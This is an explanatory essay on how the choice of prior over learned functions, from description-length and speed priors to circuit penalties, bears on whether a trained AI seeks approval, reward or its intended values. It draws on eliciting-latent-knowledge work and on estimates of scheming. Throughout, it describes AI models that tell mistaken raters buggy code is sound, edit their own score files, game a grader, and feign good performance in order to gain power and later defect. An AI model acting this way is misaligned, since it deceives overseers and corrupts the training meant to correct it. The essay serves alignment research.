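# How the choice of prior over learned functions decides whether a trained AI is expected to seek approval, reward or the intended values

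## Three goals that fit the same training data, and what a prior adds

AI alignment is the study of how to make AI systems pursue what their developers intend. Much of its theory starts from the fact that training examples determine how a model behaves on those examples but not how it behaves elsewhere. Developers of assistants and agents rely heavily on people, or automatic graders built to imitate them, to score the model's outputs. An algorithm then adjusts the network to make high-scoring outputs more likely. A model that scores well may have acquired the goal its developers intended, the goal of pleasing whoever judges it, or the goal of getting a high score. To judge which is most likely, a theorist needs a prior, which is a weighting of the possibilities that does not come from the training data.

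Informed people disagree widely on the question. *AI Goals Forecast* (Kokotajlo, 2025) laid out the goals a hypothetical future system might have, with arguments for and against each. Three forecasters then estimated the chance that reward or reinforcement would feature prominently among the system's goals at 50%, 5% and 20%.

### One assistant, three possible goals

A user asks a coding assistant whether a function will run on an empty list, and the assistant answers that it will crash. A rater runs the code, sees the crash and gives the answer nine out of ten. The training software stores the nine, and the algorithm uses it to adjust the network's weights. The true answer is also the one the rater likes and the one with the highest recorded score. Suppose the same holds for every example in training.

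At least three goals would then produce the same behaviour. The intended-value goal is the one the trainers meant to instil, which here is to answer truthfully. An approval-seeker's goal is for its raters to judge its output favourably, whether or not it is true or good. A reward-seeker's goal is a high score, as the training process records it.

The three goals lead to different behavior only in unusual situations. Suppose the rater has checked a function, missed a bug, and will mark down anyone who says the code is wrong. A model with the intended goal reports the bug anyway. An approval-seeker says the code is fine, and so does a reward-seeker, since its score depends on the rating. Now suppose the model finds that it can edit the file that stores its score, and that no rater will ever look at that file. The reward-seeker changes its score to a ten, but the approval-seeker has no reason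 to edit the file, because doing so would not change anyone's opinion.

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) considers an AI that cares about the reward number in the log files. If the AI edits the log without changing the reward that the algorithm uses, training does not strengthen that motive. Training favours the motive only while doing the task is the best way to raise the logged number. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) describes the opposite case, an AI that would exploit a bug to overwrite the reward used in training even if the logged reward stayed low. Kokotajlo distinguishes a milder variant, a model that does whatever the scoring process would have rewarded if it had still been running as before. That model does not tamper with the recorded reward but otherwise looks like a reward-seeker.

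Much published work does not separate approval from reward. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, describes a chain that runs from sensor data through an evaluation to a stored number, and groups these steps together because success at one goes so closely with success at the others during training. His analogy is an engineer who aims for good performance reviews instead of good widgets. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, count a model as reward-seeking if it represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what that grader rewards, which would include most approval-seekers. Treating approval and reward as one goal is harmless for many purposes, but the distinction matters for a prior because "what my raters think" and "the number in this register" are different things to specify, and a prior can assign them different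 probabilities.

Conflicts of this kind already occur. Højmark and colleagues asked a late training checkpoint for a random odd number while a stray block of metadata showed a grader that rewarded even ones. The model reasoned that it should output an even number and returned 4. Models with a single goal are probably rare, however, and the candidates here are simplified to make a calculation possible. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026) describes current models as seeking apparent success, which is close to approval-seeking, but attributes much of the behaviour to a kludge of motives.

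### The schemer

Most published arguments about priors concern a fourth candidate, the schemer, which performs well in training only as a means to some other long-term goal. In Carlsmith's analogy, one employee values good reviews for their own sake, while another wants them for the raise and eventually a nicer house. The schemer resembles the second employee, except that it wants good reviews as a way to gain power.

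A good score is usually said to bring a model power because training alters a model that scores badly, perhaps including its goals, and leaves a high scorer more or less as it was. Carlsmith borrows a toy example in which a robot wants to reach location B, but its trainers reward it for going to A. The robot goes to A while training could still modify it, then heads for B. He doubts parts of this story, including whether a goal would survive long training intact.

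| Candidate | Ordinary training example | Rater wrongly thinks the code is sound | Score file open to editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended-value goal | Reports the crash | Reports the bug | Leaves it alone |
| Approval-seeker | Reports the crash | Says the code is sound | Leaves it alone |
| Reward-seeker | Reports the crash | Says the code is sound | Raises its score |
| Schemer | Reports the crash | Says the code is sound, while a good score serves its plan | Edits it only if that serves its plan |

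The schemer's row depends on its plan, which could serve almost any final goal. The schemer therefore covers many candidates, and counting arguments rely on that large number.

### Bayes' rule in bits

Bayes' rule combines a prior with evidence. Write *h* for a candidate and *D* for the training data:

P(*h* | *D*) = P(*h*) × P(*D* | *h*) / P(*D*)

Taking the negative logarithm to base 2 turns the multiplication into addition:

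−log₂ P(*h* | *D*) = −log₂ P(*h*) − log₂ P(*D* | *h*) + log₂ P(*D*)

Each term is now a number of bits. The first, −log₂ P(*h*), is the candidate's prior penalty, and −log₂ P(*D* | *h*) is its misfit, which grows as the candidate makes the observed data less probable. The last term is the same for every candidate, so it drops out of any comparison. Up to a constant, a candidate's posterior penalty is its prior penalty plus its misfit, and each bit of difference between two candidates doubles the odds in favour of the one with the lower posterior penalty.

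In an invented example, the approval-seeker has a prior penalty of 127 bits, the intended-value goal 130 and the reward-seeker 135, and each has a misfit of 900 bits. The equal misfits cancel, so the prior alone determines the ranking. The approval-seeker beats the intended-value goal by 3 bits, or 8 to 1, and the intended-value goal beats the reward-seeker by 5 bits, or 32 to 1. If these are the only candidates, their probabilities are about 89%, 11% and 0.3%. A million more examples on which the three agree would raise every total by the same amount and leave the odds unchanged. Only an example on which they disagree, such as one where the rater made a mistake, can change the odds.

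The rule fits reinforcement learning only loosely, because there a model tries things and training strengthens whatever earned reward, without giving the model a set of correct answers to assign probabilities to. Mallen and Shlegeris replace fit with selection, meaning that a motive gains influence to the extent that the behaviour it causes leads training to strengthen it. They call everything else that affects a motive's chances "implicit priors". They compare the scheme to Bayesian inference and recommend weighing both selection and priors instead of betting on whichever motive selection favours most. They also point out that when the reward is flawed, intended motives are usually not the ones selection favours most. Assuming equal fit is therefore a simplification that tends to make the intended goal look more likely than it is.

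It can also be unclear whether a consideration belongs to selection or to the prior, and including it in both counts it twice. A reader of Mallen and Shlegeris's post objected that slow thinking can count against a motive only by lowering reward, which would make speed part of selection and not a prior. The reply was that this is true of explicit penalties on length, but that training might also favour shorter computations independently of reward. It also pointed to the transformer, the standard architecture for language models, which has a fixed number of layers and so a hard limit on consecutive steps within one pass, whatever the reward.

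### A prior is not yet an inductive bias

A prior describes a real network only to the extent that it matches the network's inductive bias, which is the tendency of the training procedure to produce some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well. *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (Hubinger, 2022) describes a network trained to tell blue shapes of one kind from red shapes of another. Swapping the colours after training shows that the network has consistently learned to sort by colour, although sorting by shape would have worked equally well in training. Kokotajlo describes a small network that learned to find cheese in mazes where the cheese always lay towards the top right. When experimenters moved the cheese, the network went past it to the top-right corner. In both cases, training produced one of two solutions that fit the data, and in the maze it was not the one the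 designers intended.

Hubinger acknowledges that researchers understand these biases poorly. In one scenario he considers, the outcome depends on the route that training takes, so no static weighting of finished models would predict it. In the other, training reaches much the same simple solution by any route, and a prior over finished models is the right tool. He leans slightly towards the second scenario, partly because of experiments by Mingard and colleagues (2020). Their paper, *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, estimated how likely stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the step-by-step adjustment of weights that trains neural networks, is to arrive at a given function. It compared this with the probability of getting the same function by drawing weights at random and keeping only draws that fit the training set. The two probabilities correlated strongly, with smaller differences that depended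 on the training settings. This is decent evidence that a prior can stand in for a training procedure on ordinary prediction tasks, but much weaker evidence about goals, which those tasks do not involve.

### The human simulator and the direct translator

Theorists have analyzed in some detail whether a model that only answers questions would learn to seek approval or the intended value. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a hypothetical AI that guards a diamond in a vault. One component, the predictor, works out what a series of actions will lead to and predicts what the camera will show. Another, the reporter, reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. Humans supply training answers only for scenes simple enough that they can be sure of the answers.

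Suppose both the predictor and the human reason with a web of variables linked by probabilities. The predictor's web might have a variable for what occupies each point in space. The human's has a single variable for where the diamond is, with values such as "inside the vault" or "in a robber's pack". A direct translator searches the predictor's points for the diamond and sets the human's variable to match. A human simulator takes only the video and the actions from the predictor and answers by running the human's reasoning on them. If a thief leaves a convincing fake and we ask whether the diamond is still in the vault, the direct translator answers no and the human simulator answers yes. They give identical answers on the training scenes, and Christiano and colleagues say it is not obvious which one gradient descent would find.

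*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* considers several ways to improve the training data, such as having the person who planned the tampering supply the labels, or having AI assistants help humans understand more of what is going on. For each, it describes a bad reporter that would still fit all the data. This reporter typically reasons as well as it can within human concepts and fails on tampering that those concepts cannot capture. The report concludes that something other than data would have to favour the direct translator, either an inductive bias or a regulariser, which is a term that developers add to the training objective to penalise some solutions.

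The Alignment Research Center invited proposals in 2022 and received 197. Its *ELK prize results* replies to many of them that if the human simulator is much "simpler and faster" than the direct translator, then a disguised or modified human simulator can be simpler and faster too, and training may find that instead. The condition is an assumption about a prior that penalizes both length and running time. The group was looking for worst cases, so it rejected a proposal if the human simulator won in even one plausible world. This method shows that training can produce the human simulator, but not how likely that is.

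The central contrast carries over to goals. When the rater is mistaken, the human simulator and the approval-seeker both follow the rater's belief, while the direct translator follows the facts. But answering questions differs from pursuing a goal. A human simulator only reports what a person would say. It doesn't try to please anyone, and would not tamper with a camera to improve its marks. An approval-seeker has to predict its raters and also search for actions that will please them. This search may seem like extra work, but perhaps it isn't for an agent that plans anyway, because a model with the intended goal also has to search for actions, only with a different target. The comparison is also imperfect for the intended goal, since a truthful answer only requires putting the facts into words, while helping a user also requires some grasp of what would help. The reward-seeker has no counterpart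 in the vault example, since neither reporter cares about the stored score.

### What a prior can range over

So far "candidate" has meant a goal, but goals are too loosely defined to be assigned prior probabilities. Theorists have put priors on four kinds of object that are defined more precisely.

- A function is a complete table of inputs and outputs, so two models that behave alike in every possible situation count as one, whatever their motives.
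- A program is a text in some fixed language, and a prior over programs can penalise length, running time or both.
- A circuit is a network of simple gates, which a prior can penalise for their total number or for the longest chain of them.
- A weight setting is one assignment of numbers to all of a network's connections, and the random draw that starts training already defines a prior over these.

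A prior over weights also gives a prior over functions, since each function's probability is the total probability of the weight settings that produce it. In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2018) used this link to compare random draws of weights with SGD on small logical functions, and found that the two methods produced functions with similar probabilities. A short program need not be a shallow circuit, and neither need occupy a large share of the weight settings, so a goal can be likely under a prior that favors one of these properties and unlikely under a prior that favors another.

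A comparison that someone else can check therefore goes through these steps:

1. Name the candidates, precisely enough that each one determines what the model does when truth, approval and score conflict. Say whether "schemer" means one particular goal or the whole family.
2. Fix the space and the weighting. "Simpler" is not a prior until someone says simpler in what language, or as measured by what.
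3. Work out what each candidate costs under that weighting. Only differences count, so under a description-length prior any machinery that all the candidates need in the same form cancels.
4. Add the data, charging each candidate in bits for the examples it fits badly.
5. Test the resulting prediction on a trained model, in a situation where the candidates would do different things.

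## Costing the goals by description length

Most arguments about which goal training produces rely on a description-length prior, which halves a candidate's probability for each extra bit needed to describe it. Under this prior, the ranking of approval, reward and the intended values depends on how many bits each goal adds to the description of a network that already models the world in detail. Published guesses at the differences range from a few dozen bits to several thousand.

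### Bits, programs and the choice of language

The Kolmogorov complexity of an object *x*, or K(*x*), is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs *x* in some fixed programming language. A string of a million zeros has low complexity, because a one-line loop prints it. The results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have a complexity close to a million, because no program does much better than listing them. The prior gives each object the probability

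P(*x*) = 2^(−K(*x*))

which Vitányi (2012), in *Conditional Kolmogorov Complexity and Universal Probability*, describes as a rigorous form of Occam's razor. For the probabilities to add up to no more than one, no valid program may be the beginning of another.

Someone has to choose the language. Any general-purpose language can run programs from any other with the help of an interpreter, so a change of language alters an object's complexity by at most roughly the length of an interpreter. This is the invariance theorem. For two languages *U* and *V* there is a constant *c* such that, for every *x*,

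|K_U(*x*) − K_V(*x*)| ≤ *c*

The constant hardly matters for very long strings, but it might matter when comparing goals. The theorem limits how much a new language can change each candidate's length, but the change need not be the same for every candidate. One can become longer while another becomes shorter, so with a constant of 5,000 bits, the gap between them could move by as much as 10,000. Carlsmith says that discussions often ignore the constant and that he does not know whether it matters here. He also suspects that some people tacitly assume "simplicity realism", the view that different measures all track one objective simplicity. Since no algorithm can compute K in general, any figure for a real network is an upper bound or a guess.

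### The cost of a goal given a world model

A goal sits inside a network that also contains a world model, the part that represents how the world and its people work. The useful quantity is therefore conditional complexity. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Algorithmic information theory*, define K(*x* | *y*) as the complexity of *x* when the program gets *y* for free. Among the basic properties that Hutter (2007), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, lists is one that splits a joint cost into two parts. For a world model *W* and a goal *g* it gives, up to a small correction,

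K(*W*, *g*) = K(*W*) + K(*g* | *W*)

If two networks have the same world model, the first term cancels and only K(*g* | *W*) affects the odds.

This term can be small even for a complicated goal. Suppose a world model has a million entries, and one of them represents what a rater thinks of an answer. A 20-bit index can pick out any entry, because 2^20 is slightly more than a million. Explaining from scratch what a rater is and what it means to think well of an answer might take millions of bits. Specifying a goal that reuses the entry takes only the index and an instruction to pursue whatever it picks out. Writers on the subject call this a pointer.

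The pointer also has to pick out the right thing in unfamiliar situations. *How likely is deceptive alignment?* compares a model with such a pointer to a duckling that follows the first thing it sees. This rule is short and usually leads to the mother. If something else appears first, the duckling follows that, and nothing it later learns about mothers will change its behaviour. The description length of a pointer to the intended goal is therefore the length of the shortest rule that still finds the right target outside training, since a shorter rule may find it only in training.

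### Christiano's trillion-bit example

In 2021 Paul Christiano gave illustrative description lengths for the two question-answering models from the vault example. Both need the same world model, which takes a trillion bits. The human simulator needs 1,000 more bits to find the place in the world model that represents what people will enter as the answer, and to copy it out. The direct translator instead needs 10,000 more bits, because it has to connect states of the world model with sentences, and much of what words mean can't be captured by a short rule.

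The totals are *N* + 1,000 and *N* + 10,000 bits. The gap of 9,000 bits gives the human simulator odds of 2^9,000 to 1, a number with 2,710 digits. These odds don't depend on the size of the world model, so under this prior the gap is enough to make the human simulator the expected result, even though it is less than a hundred-millionth of the total.

The figures are invented, but there is an argument for their order. The world model already contains people who speak the language, so the human simulator can use them, while the direct translator has to specify the language again.

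Christiano's proposed repair changes the prior so that the translator's rules save bits elsewhere. It uses a network with two output parts, or heads, on one shared world model. One head is the direct translator and the other is the human simulator. An imaginary process fills in the network in two stages:

1. It draws both heads and half of the world model at random, leaving out everything about how people answer questions.
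2. It draws the rest of the world model at random, again and again, until the two heads agree on every question in the training set.

If a random filling passes the test with probability *p*, discarding the failures multiplies each survivor's probability by 1/*p*, which shortens its description by log₂(1/*p*) bits. A test that one filling in 1,024 passes therefore saves 10 bits. Christiano's test, which requires the heads to agree, is far harder to pass. The human simulator's head reports what the people in the world model would say, so the heads agree only if those people use language correctly, and people drawn at random would almost always talk nonsense. Christiano supposes that they use language correctly with probability 2^(−10,000), the same as the probability of drawing a correct set of translation rules, so the test saves 10,000 bits.

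| Network | First stage | Second stage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human simulator alone | – | – | *N* + 1,000 |
| Direct translator alone | – | – | *N* + 10,000 |
| Both heads, no test | *N*/2 + 11,000 | *N*/2 | *N* + 11,000 |
| Both heads, with the test | *N*/2 + 11,000 | *N*/2 − 10,000 | *N* + 1,000 |

One reader calculated that the saving should be 9,000 bits, the difference between the two heads, which would leave the repaired network 1,000 bits behind. Christiano replied that the saving depends only on how rarely randomly drawn people would answer correctly, not on the cost of looking up their answers.

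Even if everything works, the result is a tie. A network could always pass the test by making one head a copy of the other, so Christiano expected to recover at most the bits used for the translator. To break the tie, he proposed adding examples on which a quick human label is wrong and a slower, more careful process corrects it. A simulator of the quick labels then no longer fits the data. If a simulator of the careful process takes 2,000 bits, its total is *N* + 2,000, and the network with the direct translator is favored because it is 1,000 bits shorter. Christiano described the assumptions behind this step as somewhat heroic.

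An ordinary description-length prior could in principle allow the same saving by itself, because a short program could search for people whose answers make the heads agree. That program would have to repeat an enormous search for every question, so any penalty on computation would count heavily against it.

### When a model of people supplies the language

The 10,000 bits in the example are a cost given the world model, and they assume that the translator cannot reuse the language already there. Hubinger (2021), in *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, examines this assumption. He compares two networks that derive statements about the world from the same world model. The honest one converts a question into the network's internal language, finds the answer among the derived statements and puts it into words. The mimicking one looks for a derived statement of the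 form "the human answers *a* to question *q*" and outputs *a*. It can treat the question as a string of characters without interpreting it. Since everything else is shared, the honest network is at least as probable when

K(honest translation | *W*) ≤ K(mimicry | *W*)

Without the world model, honest translation clearly needs a longer description. With it, Hubinger thinks the difference may well disappear, because a world model that includes people should contain much about language that the translator can reuse. He gives two cases in which this would fail. The world model might represent people as collections of neurons, accurately enough to predict what they say but without representing what any word means. Or it might contain a usable version of the procedure people use to turn facts into words, but with their mistakes included, because it has to predict those too. The shortest way to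 reuse the procedure would be to copy it whole, and the "honest" translator would then make the same mistakes.

The result therefore depends a good deal on how detailed and how separable the model of people is. The direct translator would benefit most from a model that kept what people know, how they speak and where they go wrong in separate parts, because it could use the part about speech and ignore the part about errors. Hubinger assumes for the rest of his analysis that the translator has the longer description, because otherwise there would be no problem to solve.

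Answering honestly also requires some knowledge of the listener. A commenter on *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* points out that many different sentences can correctly answer the same question. To match the training data, the model has to choose the one a human would have used, which takes a good understanding of how people think. A reader of Hubinger's post extends the point to open questions, such as how to design a chair, where someone has to decide which of many true things are worth saying. A direct translator that does this well already contains much of a human simulator, so the two models differ less in description length, but it is also harder to say exactly what they do differently.

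### Two attacks on the two-headed network

Hubinger tests Christiano's repair by looking for unwanted networks that would do even better under the new prior. He first restates the repair in an equivalent form, with one head that gives the answer and another that indicates whether a check has passed. The prior keeps only networks whose check passes on every training input. The network's first-stage parameters define the check, so an unwanted network can use a different one.

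In the first attack, a human simulator checks whether its world model can predict the second half of every training input from the first half. Hardly any world model drawn at random could do this, so the check saves a huge number of bits, perhaps most of the trillion. The honest network can run this check too, along with its own check that the heads agree. But a world model that predicts the inputs this well probably already contains people who speak correctly, so requiring the heads to agree rules out almost no more world models and saves almost no more bits. With Christiano's figures, the two networks save the same amount on the world model, but the honest one needs 11,000 bits for its heads and the human simulator needs 1,000. The honest network therefore needs 10,000 more bits overall, a slightly larger gap than before the repair.

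This happens because the prior has access to the training data. Hubinger's fix is to require the check to pass on every possible input. But requiring agreement on every input is too strict, because people will be wrong about sufficiently strange questions, and an honest network should then disagree with them. The honest network's check therefore has to exempt questions that the people in its world model could not understand.

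The second attack, which Hubinger calls "rocks for brains", exploits this exemption. A modelled human who understands nothing is exempt on every question, so the check always passes. Such a human is also very easy to specify. If specifying one takes 50 bits (an invented figure), a random second stage passes the check with probability at least 2^(−50). The check then saves at most 50 bits, but the repair needs a saving of 10,000. A network with such a human could not predict the training answers, but this doesn't change the saving, because the prior determines it before those answers are taken into account.

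Hubinger considers the first attack essentially fatal to Christiano's version and the second essentially fatal to his own. He suggests limiting the check to basic facts about the world, which requires defining "basic" without referring to a model of a human. He does not expect that to be very hard. So far, no prior in this line of work favors the direct translator without assumptions that its proponents themselves call doubtful.

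### Where the recorded score fits

These calculations don't include a separate description length for reward. Christiano's human simulator points to what is recorded in the training set, but in his setting that record is just the human's answer. When people score an assistant, the rater's opinion and the stored score are separate entries in the assistant's world model.

A network whose goal points to the recorded score needs a world model that covers its own training. It has to represent that something scores its outputs and that each score is recorded and matched to an output. The goal also has to specify whether it means the logged number, the number the algorithm uses or the verdict the grader would give. It has to specify a time span too. Carlsmith's version of the reward-seeker cares about reward within the episode, the stretch of time over which training pushes the model to perform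 well.

A pointer to approval has similar requirements. The world model has to represent the raters, and the goal has to specify whose opinion counts and when, since a rater's first impression can differ from her view after an hour of checking. If the world model represents the whole chain from opinion to stored score, a network that can point to one can reach the other in a single step, because the opinion causes the score. The description lengths of the two goals therefore differ by at most the number of bits needed to describe that step. If it takes 10 bits, the prior probabilities of the approval-seeker and the reward-seeker are within a factor of about 1,000 of each other.

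Whether approval or reward has the shorter description probably depends on the training. Human writing is full of people trying to please one another and contains little about reward variables, so a network that has learned mainly from text should need a shorter pointer to approval. If the grader is sometimes a person, sometimes another model and sometimes a set of software tests, "the score" covers every case, while "approval" needs a longer definition. Nobody has measured either description length. Carlsmith discusses a related claim by Hubinger and co-authors, that predicting the next word with as little error as possible is about as simple as the simplest long-term goals. He does not see why that should be much simpler than reward within the episode.

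### Why the intended values might be cheap

If human values are as complicated as people often say, a network would need many bits to list them in its goal. Its goal could instead point to "what these people want", leaving the network to work out the details later. A commenter on *Does SGD produce deceptive alignment?* suggests a goal of this kind, which is to learn the training objective while running and then follow it, but concedes that a network is unlikely to acquire such a goal early in training.

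Such pointers would be short if the natural abstraction hypothesis, developed by the researcher John Wentworth, is true. It holds that very different learners arrive at many of the same high-level concepts, because those concepts summarise the information about a system that is relevant far away from it. Trees and temperature are clear examples. If what a person wants is also such a concept, a capable world model will represent it, and a goal can point to that representation.

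Pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, should also help, because it uses large amounts of text that constantly refer to what people want. Two recent experiments show how little extra information can redirect a pretrained network. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil et al., 2026) defines the complexity of a task as the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on it, and estimates that length when the program can use a trained model's weights without counting them toward its length. The programs contain compressed examples, small changes to the weights, or a prompt. On school mathematics problems, the pretrained models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on their own, while a program of 4,358 bits brought the largest one to 72.2%. After pretraining, a smaller model from the same family needed a program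 of about five million bits to reach its best score. After the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, programs longer than about 10,000 bits barely improved its score further, although that training had included problems of the same kind.

In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) made an even smaller change. They used reinforcement learning to adjust just 13 numbers (208 bits in total), which raised the score of a model with about seven billion parameters from 76% to 91% on the same kind of problem. When they trained the same 13 numbers on worked solutions instead, the score rose only to 83%. Their explanation is that the model also has to absorb the many details of a worked solution that have nothing to do with being right, while a right-or-wrong reward carries at most one bit per attempt.

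These figures are upper bounds, since a shorter program may exist that nobody has found. They also leave out the software libraries and, for Morris and colleagues, the fixed random matrices through which the 13 numbers act on the weights. They support the general point that using something a network already represents adds very little description length. But because they concern a skill rather than a goal, they cannot show whether "what the user wants" has a shorter pointer than "what the rater will like".

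The argument also shortens the descriptions of the rival goals. "What these people say they want" and "what these people will rate highly" are just as familiar from human writing, and in training they pick out the same outputs. Good concepts therefore make the description of the intended values roughly as short as that of approval, but they don't make it the shortest.

A more basic objection is that the shortest network may contain no such concepts. *How likely is deceptive alignment?* distinguishes what a network stores in its weights from what it computes in its activations each time it runs. Only the first adds to description length. One reader who pressed Hubinger on the description length of pointers ended up agreeing with him that, if simplicity is all that counts, the weights might hold little more than a model of physics. The network would derive its concepts of people and their wishes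 as it ran, so a goal in the weights would have no stored concept to point to. An arbitrary simple goal would then have a clear advantage over the intended one. The objection is weaker for the networks people actually train than for a pure description-length prior, because real networks have limited time to compute and store a great deal in their weights.

### How much a schemer saves

A schemer can have almost any long-term goal, so training could settle on whichever one is simplest. Carlsmith asks how large this advantage is, and begins by separating three meanings of simplicity.

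- Re-writing simplicity is the length of the program someone would get by writing out the network's algorithm in a language such as Python. It is close to Kolmogorov complexity and depends on the language in the same way.
- Parameter simplicity is the number of the network's own parameters that the algorithm takes up. Carlsmith prefers this measure because it refers to a resource that training really has to share out.
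- Trivial simplicity is just another name for high prior probability. "The murderer is a man" counts as simpler than "the murderer is a man with brown hair and a dog" only because more suspects fit it. Nobody can use this sense to justify a prior, since it presupposes one.

He then makes two estimates. For the first, he assumes that a trillion-parameter model has at least 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty and uses at most 1% of its parameters to represent them, or at most a million parameters per concept. A schemer whose goal takes one parameter would therefore save at most 999,999 parameters, about a millionth of the network.

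Even this is too generous, because a schemer must also understand honesty and reward, if only to perform well in training. It can save bits only on the pointer to its goal. Carlsmith's example is a model that knows both pleasure and *wabi-sabi*, the Japanese appreciation of imperfect and impermanent beauty. The second concept may take far more parameters to represent, but once the model has both, it is not obvious that pursuing the second takes more. If the model stores its concepts in a numbered list, simplest first, with pleasure at number 15 and *wabi-sabi* at number 125,355, the indices take 4 bits and 17 bits, a difference of 13.

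For the second estimate, Carlsmith imagines a world model with 2^50 concepts, about a quadrillion. A 50-bit index can pick out any of them, so with an efficient code the average pointer is no longer than 50 bits. At one parameter per bit, a schemer saves at most about 50 parameters, or a twenty-billionth of the network, compared with a model whose goal has a pointer of average length. He warns that the details could get tricky. For example, an instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest may need several pointers and rules for combining them.

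Carlsmith concludes that the advantage may be very small, but under a literal description-length prior, a 50-bit saving means odds of about a quadrillion to one. These conclusions differ because they rest on different reasons why simplicity matters. Carlsmith is most convinced by the argument that a simpler algorithm leaves parameters free for other work that increases reward, and 50 parameters in a trillion can do very little. Under the literal prior, each extra bit halves the probability, regardless of the size of the rest of the network. Calling the saving decisive therefore assumes that training follows the prior down to individual bits, which is a much stronger claim than that training favors simple solutions.

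Carlsmith also points out that if training selected the long-term goal with the shortest description, the resulting schemer might want to maximise hydrogen, even if its training had been entirely about collecting gold coins. He doubts this, and notes that most stories about schemers give them goals with some connection to their training. One could reply that concepts prominent in training come to have shorter descriptions, but that would also apply to the intended goal and the reward, which are among the most prominent.

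### Counting the whole network

The prior applies to the complete network, which includes a world model, a planning procedure and whatever connects the goal to behaviour, as well as the goal itself. A common mistake in these comparisons is to measure the description length of the goal alone. *How likely is deceptive alignment?* assumes that all the candidates have the same world model and planning procedure, and then compares only their goals. This is valid as long as every candidate needs the other parts in the same form.

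Suppose a network answers questions about engine faults from sensor readings that don't depend on people. Only the human simulator then needs a model of the labellers. If that model takes 50,000 bits and the rest of the world model takes *M* bits, Christiano's figures of 1,000 bits for the human simulator's head and 10,000 for the direct translator's give totals of *M* + 51,000 and *M* + 10,000. The direct translator is therefore shorter by 41,000 bits, although comparing only the heads would favour the human simulator. Similarly, the goals of approval-seekers and reward-seekers are short only if the network would have modelled its raters or its training anyway.

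The schemer has a short goal, but it may also need extra machinery to work out that good performance serves its plan and to notice when it could safely stop cooperating. When someone at his talk objected that this makes a schemer strictly more complex, Hubinger replied that it needs more computation but not a longer description, because it works out what its trainers want each time it runs. Carlsmith is less sure. He thinks the extra reasoning could take up parameters of its own, particularly if a network's planning is a messy set of habits rather than one general procedure. Suppose the schemer's goal saves 20 bits. If a routine for spotting opportunities adds 35, the schemer's description is 15 bits longer overall, and the odds against it are about 33,000 to 1. If its general planner can do all this without any addition, the schemer keeps its 20-bit advantage, and its only disadvantage is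 a longer running time, which description length doesn't count.

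## Adding a penalty on time, circuit size or depth

A prior that also penalises computation makes schemers and human simulators less likely, since both may have to repeat a lot of reasoning on every input. The size of this effect depends on the kind of computation penalised and on how many bits of penalty each step adds. Writers often use "the speed prior" to mean different penalties.

### The family of speed priors

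The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the original speed prior in 2002. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, compare it with a relative based on a measure by Leonid Levin, which adds a program's length in bits to the logarithm of its running time. For a program *p* that takes *t* steps to output *x*, Levin's cost is

|*p*| + log₂ *t*

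Summing over all programs that output *x* gives a prior:

S_Levin(*x*) = Σ 2^(−|*p*|) / *t*

Schmidhuber's version is, up to a constant factor,

S_Schmidhuber(*x*) = Σ 2^(−2|*p*|) / *t*

Doubling a program's running time halves its contribution under either formula. Adding one bit to its length halves the contribution in Levin's version and quarters it in Schmidhuber's original speed prior, which therefore penalizes length more heavily relative to time.

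Both are lenient towards slow programs. One that runs a million times longer than its rival loses only about 20 bits, which would hardly dent the 9,000-bit gap in Christiano's example. Writers on alignment usually have a harsher penalty in mind, with a fixed price per step:

cost = |*p*| + λ*t*

Here λ is the penalty for each extra step, measured in bits of description. At λ = 0.01, a thousand extra steps add a penalty of 10 bits.

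Running time also varies between inputs, so a prior that penalizes it must use either the average or the maximum. *Deception?! I ain’t got time for that!* (Colognese, 2022) argues for the average. Suppose a program needs 100 steps on easy inputs and 1,000 on hard ones. If it spends 500 extra steps plotting on the easy inputs, its maximum is still 1,000, so only a penalty on the average counts the extra steps. Hubinger, in *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, expects such a penalty to discourage deception on easy inputs but not necessarily on those that need long reasoning anyway.

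Other members of the family apply to circuits. Circuit size is the total number of gates, which measures the total work. Circuit depth is the number of gates in the longest chain, which measures how long the work takes if every gate runs as soon as its inputs are ready.

Some of these penalties can't define a probability distribution on their own. Infinitely many programs finish within any given number of steps, because a program can contain any number of instructions that it never executes. A penalty on time alone gives them all the same weight, so their total weight is infinite, and the prior also needs a description-length term.

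A penalty on circuit size doesn't need a separate term for description length, because size is already a kind of description length. A gate with two inputs can compute any of 16 functions, and each input can come from any wire. In a circuit with about a million wires, specifying one gate takes 44 bits, 4 for the function and 20 for each input. A prior that penalizes each gate by at least that many bits keeps its total weight finite without another term. A circuit with one output and a depth of 20 can contain about a million gates, and each further level doubles the maximum. The number of possible circuits grows so fast with depth that no fixed penalty per level can keep the total finite, so a depth prior over circuits of every depth also needs a term for size or length.

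### Looking up the answer or simulating a person

By the time anyone asks about the diamond in the vault, the predictor has already computed where it is. A direct translator only has to look this up, whereas a human simulator has to run the human's reasoning on the predicted video, even to answer one simple question. Christiano and colleagues therefore consider penalising the reporter for the computation it uses. Both reporters rely on the same predictor, so the predictor's running time doesn't affect the comparison between them.

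The translator's speed advantage could disappear if the predictor is much larger than the human's model of the world. Christiano and colleagues imagine a predictor with 10^13 variables. If a question about the diamond depends on one variable in a thousand, the translator has to read ten billion values, and a human simulator that needs only a billion steps would be faster. The human's model stays the same size as the AI grows, so a simulator with a fixed running time would eventually be faster than the translator.

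But the human simulator in their example doesn't have a fixed running time. It reasons as well as it can within human concepts, and because perfect reasoning about the real world is impossibly slow, more computation keeps improving its answers. The translator can reuse reasoning that the predictor has already done. As the AI grows, the translator has more to reuse, so its advantage might last.

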